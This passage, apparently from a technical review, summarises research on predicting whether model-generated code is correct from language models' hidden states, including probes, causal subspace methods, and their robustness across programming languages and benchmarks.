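Thirty tasks are too few to exclude a small benefit, but an earlier experiment also found none: the success rate was 43.3% without steering and 38.8% with steering towards passing programs. Steering the other way clearly made the results worse in both experiments, so the direction does affect the code. Miglani and colleagues suggest that a pass/fail signal is too general to repair a program. One program may need a different loop boundary and another a missing update, and a single direction averaged over many failures can't supply both.

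### When the language or the benchmark changes

Most of these probes were tested on problems similar to their training problems. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, compared how well six predictors worked when the benchmark or the programming language changed. Two generators, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote ten candidates per problem and then judged their own programs.

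For most of the predictors, the generator reads the problem, one candidate program, and then a question about whether the program is correct. It has to answer "Yes" or "No" immediately, without reasoning. Campos and colleagues call this the judging pass.

| Predictor | What it measures | Trained on test results? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | the probability of the answer "Yes" | no |
| Probe | the full hidden state just before the answer | yes |
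| LAT | how far the state lies along one direction that separates passing from failing programs | yes |
| Value probe | six numbers from the part of the state that controls the answer | yes |
| Counterfactual simulation | what happens when those six numbers replace the ones for other programs | yes |
| EigenScore | how much the final states of several candidates differ | no |

EigenScore gives one score per problem, on the theory that a model that can solve a problem writes similar solutions each time. The other five methods score each candidate solution separately.

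Campos and colleagues tested whether predictors work across programming languages, using 454 LiveCodeBench problems in Python, C++ and Java. They trained each predictor on one language and tested it on another, using only problems that were not in the training data. The table gives pooled AUROC for predicting whether a program passes its tests, averaged over the languages and three splits of the problems.

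| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.759 | 0.755 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| Probe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| LAT | 0.807 | 0.799 | 0.760 | 0.666 |
| Value probe | 0.861 | 0.810 | 0.846 | 0.666 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.848 | 0.806 | 0.820 | 0.710 |

The probe performs much better than confidence in a familiar language. In a new language, its advantage shrinks to 0.035 for Qwen3-Coder, which is no longer statistically significant, and disappears for gpt-oss. Confidence performs about as well as before because its only adjustable setting is a temperature, so it learns almost nothing specific to the familiar languages. LAT and the two methods based on the six numbers are still significantly better than confidence for Qwen3-Coder, by about 0.05, but no trained method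 is significantly better for gpt-oss.

Changing the benchmark had a similar effect. Campos and colleagues trained a probe for Qwen3-Coder on BigCodeBench, and it scored 0.697 on LiveCodeBench. A probe trained on LiveCodeBench itself scored 0.844 there, and confidence scored 0.815 without any such training. When the LiveCodeBench probe was applied to BigCodeBench, it scored 0.656 and confidence scored 0.650. The probe lost little in this direction only because every method is weak on BigCodeBench, where even a probe trained on that benchmark scored just 0.688.

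In a new language, every method scored between 0.58 and 0.64 within problems for both generators, much lower than the pooled scores of 0.67 to 0.81. A method that scores 0.60 ranks the correct program above the incorrect one in three pairs out of five. Plain confidence was the best within-problem method for Qwen3-Coder, at 0.629.

Campos and colleagues then trained the same kind of probe on three states, one from the judging pass and two from when the generator was writing the program. They used a slightly different set of candidates. This table gives the most direct evidence of what the probes detect.

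| State | Qwen3-Coder, pooled | Qwen3-Coder, within problem | gpt-oss, pooled | gpt-oss, within problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging pass | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.851 | 0.772 |
| Last token of the code | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.864 | 0.781 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.524 |

These results are for familiar languages. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe given only the problem does as well on the pooled measure as one given the program. The problem-only probe's within-problem AUROC should be exactly 0.5, because the hidden state is the same for every candidate, and the small departures from 0.5 are presumably numerical noise.

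For gpt-oss, by contrast, the hidden state after the code does help to tell candidates apart, with a within-problem AUROC of 0.781. Together with the DiffuCoder results, this means that hidden states can contain information about the individual program. But in a new language the gpt-oss figure falls to 0.623, so the part of the signal that would be useful for choosing a program transfers badly.

EigenScore was no better than averages of the single-candidate methods at predicting whether at least half of a problem's candidates pass. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, it scored 0.504, about chance, while the averages scored 0.877 to 0.912. It matched them only on BigCodeBench. EigenScore may do poorly elsewhere because a model can make the same mistake in every candidate.

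The comparison is somewhat unfair to gpt-oss as a judge, because it normally reasons before it answers. On 498 candidates, allowing it about 1,100 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC of its confidence from 0.68 to 0.73. Long reasoning helped the trained verifiers in *Aletheia* much more, perhaps because gpt-oss had not been trained to judge code.

### Predicting whether the verdict is right

Campos and colleagues also asked whether one can tell when the model's own "Yes" or "No" is correct. This differs from asking whether the program is correct. Candidate C for `next_perfect_square` is wrong, so the model's verdict is right if it rejects C and wrong if it accepts it. A reliable way to tell would let a system rely on some verdicts and run tests for the others.

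Such a filter would be useful because the two models' verdicts on their own programs are often wrong. Averaged over correct and incorrect programs, their accuracy was between 57% and 74%. A model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to the answer it gave, only weakly indicates whether a verdict is right.

| Predictor of a right verdict | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
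|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Value probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |

The last two methods come from work on natural-language questions, where Huang and colleagues found that they remained accurate on unfamiliar data. An ordinary probe uses any feature of the hidden state that correlates with correctness in its training data, including features that don't predict correctness elsewhere. The causal methods first look for the part of the state that determines the model's answer.

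To find it, Campos and colleagues run the model on two programs, a base and a source. They stop the base run at a certain layer, replace part of its hidden state with the same part of the source's state, and let the run continue:

h_new = h_base + R Rᵀ (h_source − h_base)

The six columns of the matrix R define a six-dimensional subspace, and multiplying a vector by R Rᵀ keeps only the part that lies in that subspace. For example, if states have two coordinates and the subspace is the first coordinate, a base state of (2, 5) and a source state of (−1, 3) give (−1, 5). The first coordinate comes from the source and the second from the base.

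Training adjusts R until the swap makes the base run give the source's answer, so the swap must change the answer only when the two verdicts differ. The model's weights stay fixed, and the training pairs include only programs for which the model's verdict was right.

Counterfactual simulation then swaps the hidden state from each new program into 16 fixed bases and measures how consistently they produce that program's verdict. If the state clearly encodes "Yes" or "No", most of the bases should give that answer. The value probe works without swaps. It trains a linear classifier to predict "Yes" or "No" from the six numbers, and treats a probability far from one half as a sign that the verdict is reliable.

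The value probe worked for one model, Qwen3-Coder. On that model's verdicts in a new language, it beat the best non-causal method by an average of 0.042 (±0.021) and led in all three splits of the problems. Random six-dimensional subspaces scored between 0.48 and 0.61, so using fewer dimensions doesn't by itself explain the benefit. The probe's advantage came from recognising problems on which the model judges badly. It was no better than the other methods at finding misjudged candidates within a problem, where every trained method scored about 0.62.

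For gpt-oss, the causal methods had no significant advantage. At some layers the swaps changed the answer as intended more than 90% of the time, yet a value probe there scored only 0.52 to 0.58. A subspace can evidently control what the model answers without indicating whether the answer is right. For program correctness, the causal methods did not beat the best simpler method on either model. They also need several GPU hours of training for each layer, although once R is known, the value probe takes as little compute to use as any other probe.

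No method reliably predicted which verdicts were right on a new benchmark. For Qwen3-Coder, all three trained methods fell below 0.5 when they moved from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench. The published acceptance rates imply that when the model accepts a program, it is right about 76% of the time on LiveCodeBench but only about 46% of the time on BigCodeBench. This may explain the drop, because a predictor that learned on LiveCodeBench to treat a firm "Yes" as a sign of a right verdict would often be wrong on BigCodeBench.

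### Which direction stands for correctness?

If hidden states contain a general signal of correctness, different ways of extracting it should agree. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tried 576 combinations of method, prompt, token, training data, benchmark and model. In each test, the method had to pick the correct program from four candidates for the same problem, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

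They compared two ways to derive a direction from the hidden states of paired correct and incorrect programs. One takes the difference between the average hidden states of the correct and incorrect programs. The other, which LAT uses, applies principal component analysis to find the direction along which the pairs differ most. If the programs in a pair differ mostly in length, this method may find a direction for length. The difference between averages was usually better on both benchmarks, and no other choice they tested had a consistently better option. LAT's results in the comparison by Campos and colleagues might therefore improve with the simpler method.

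The best hidden state to use depended on the benchmark. With one prompt format, averaging the states over the whole program picked the right candidate in 71% to 77% of BigCodeBench tasks, while using only the last token's state did so in 48% to 54%. On HumanEval the last token did better, at 65% to 75% compared with 50% to 64% for the average.

The training data mattered even more on BigCodeBench. Averaged over all the settings, directions fitted to that benchmark's own programs succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 35% for directions fitted to an extended version of MBPP and 22% for those fitted to tasks and programs written entirely by language models. The last figure is no better than guessing. On HumanEval the drop was smaller, from 50% with its own programs to 43% with the extended MBPP and 42% with the model-written data.

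Ribeiro and colleagues suspected that the pairs were too noisy, because a correct and an incorrect program usually differ in many ways besides the bug. So they created incorrect programs by changing one small thing in correct ones, such as replacing `==` with `!=`. A direction fitted to these pairs identified the correct program in 83% of new pairs of the same kind from BigCodeBench. But its accuracy on the ordinary four-way choice was only 20%, compared with 57% for directions fitted to the benchmark's usual pairs. On HumanEval the difference was small (48% compared with 53%).

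The usual pairs may also have made the task too easy, because the correct program in each is the benchmark's reference solution and the wrong one comes from a language model. If the four-way test uses the same kinds of program, a direction can do well by separating reference code from model-written code, a shortcut that was also open to CodeRL's critic. The single-change pairs remove that shortcut, since both programs derive from the reference solution. Reliance on the shortcut would explain why success at spotting small bugs transferred so poorly. It would also help explain why the best results here look stronger than the within-problem figures of Campos and colleagues, whose candidates all came from the generator.
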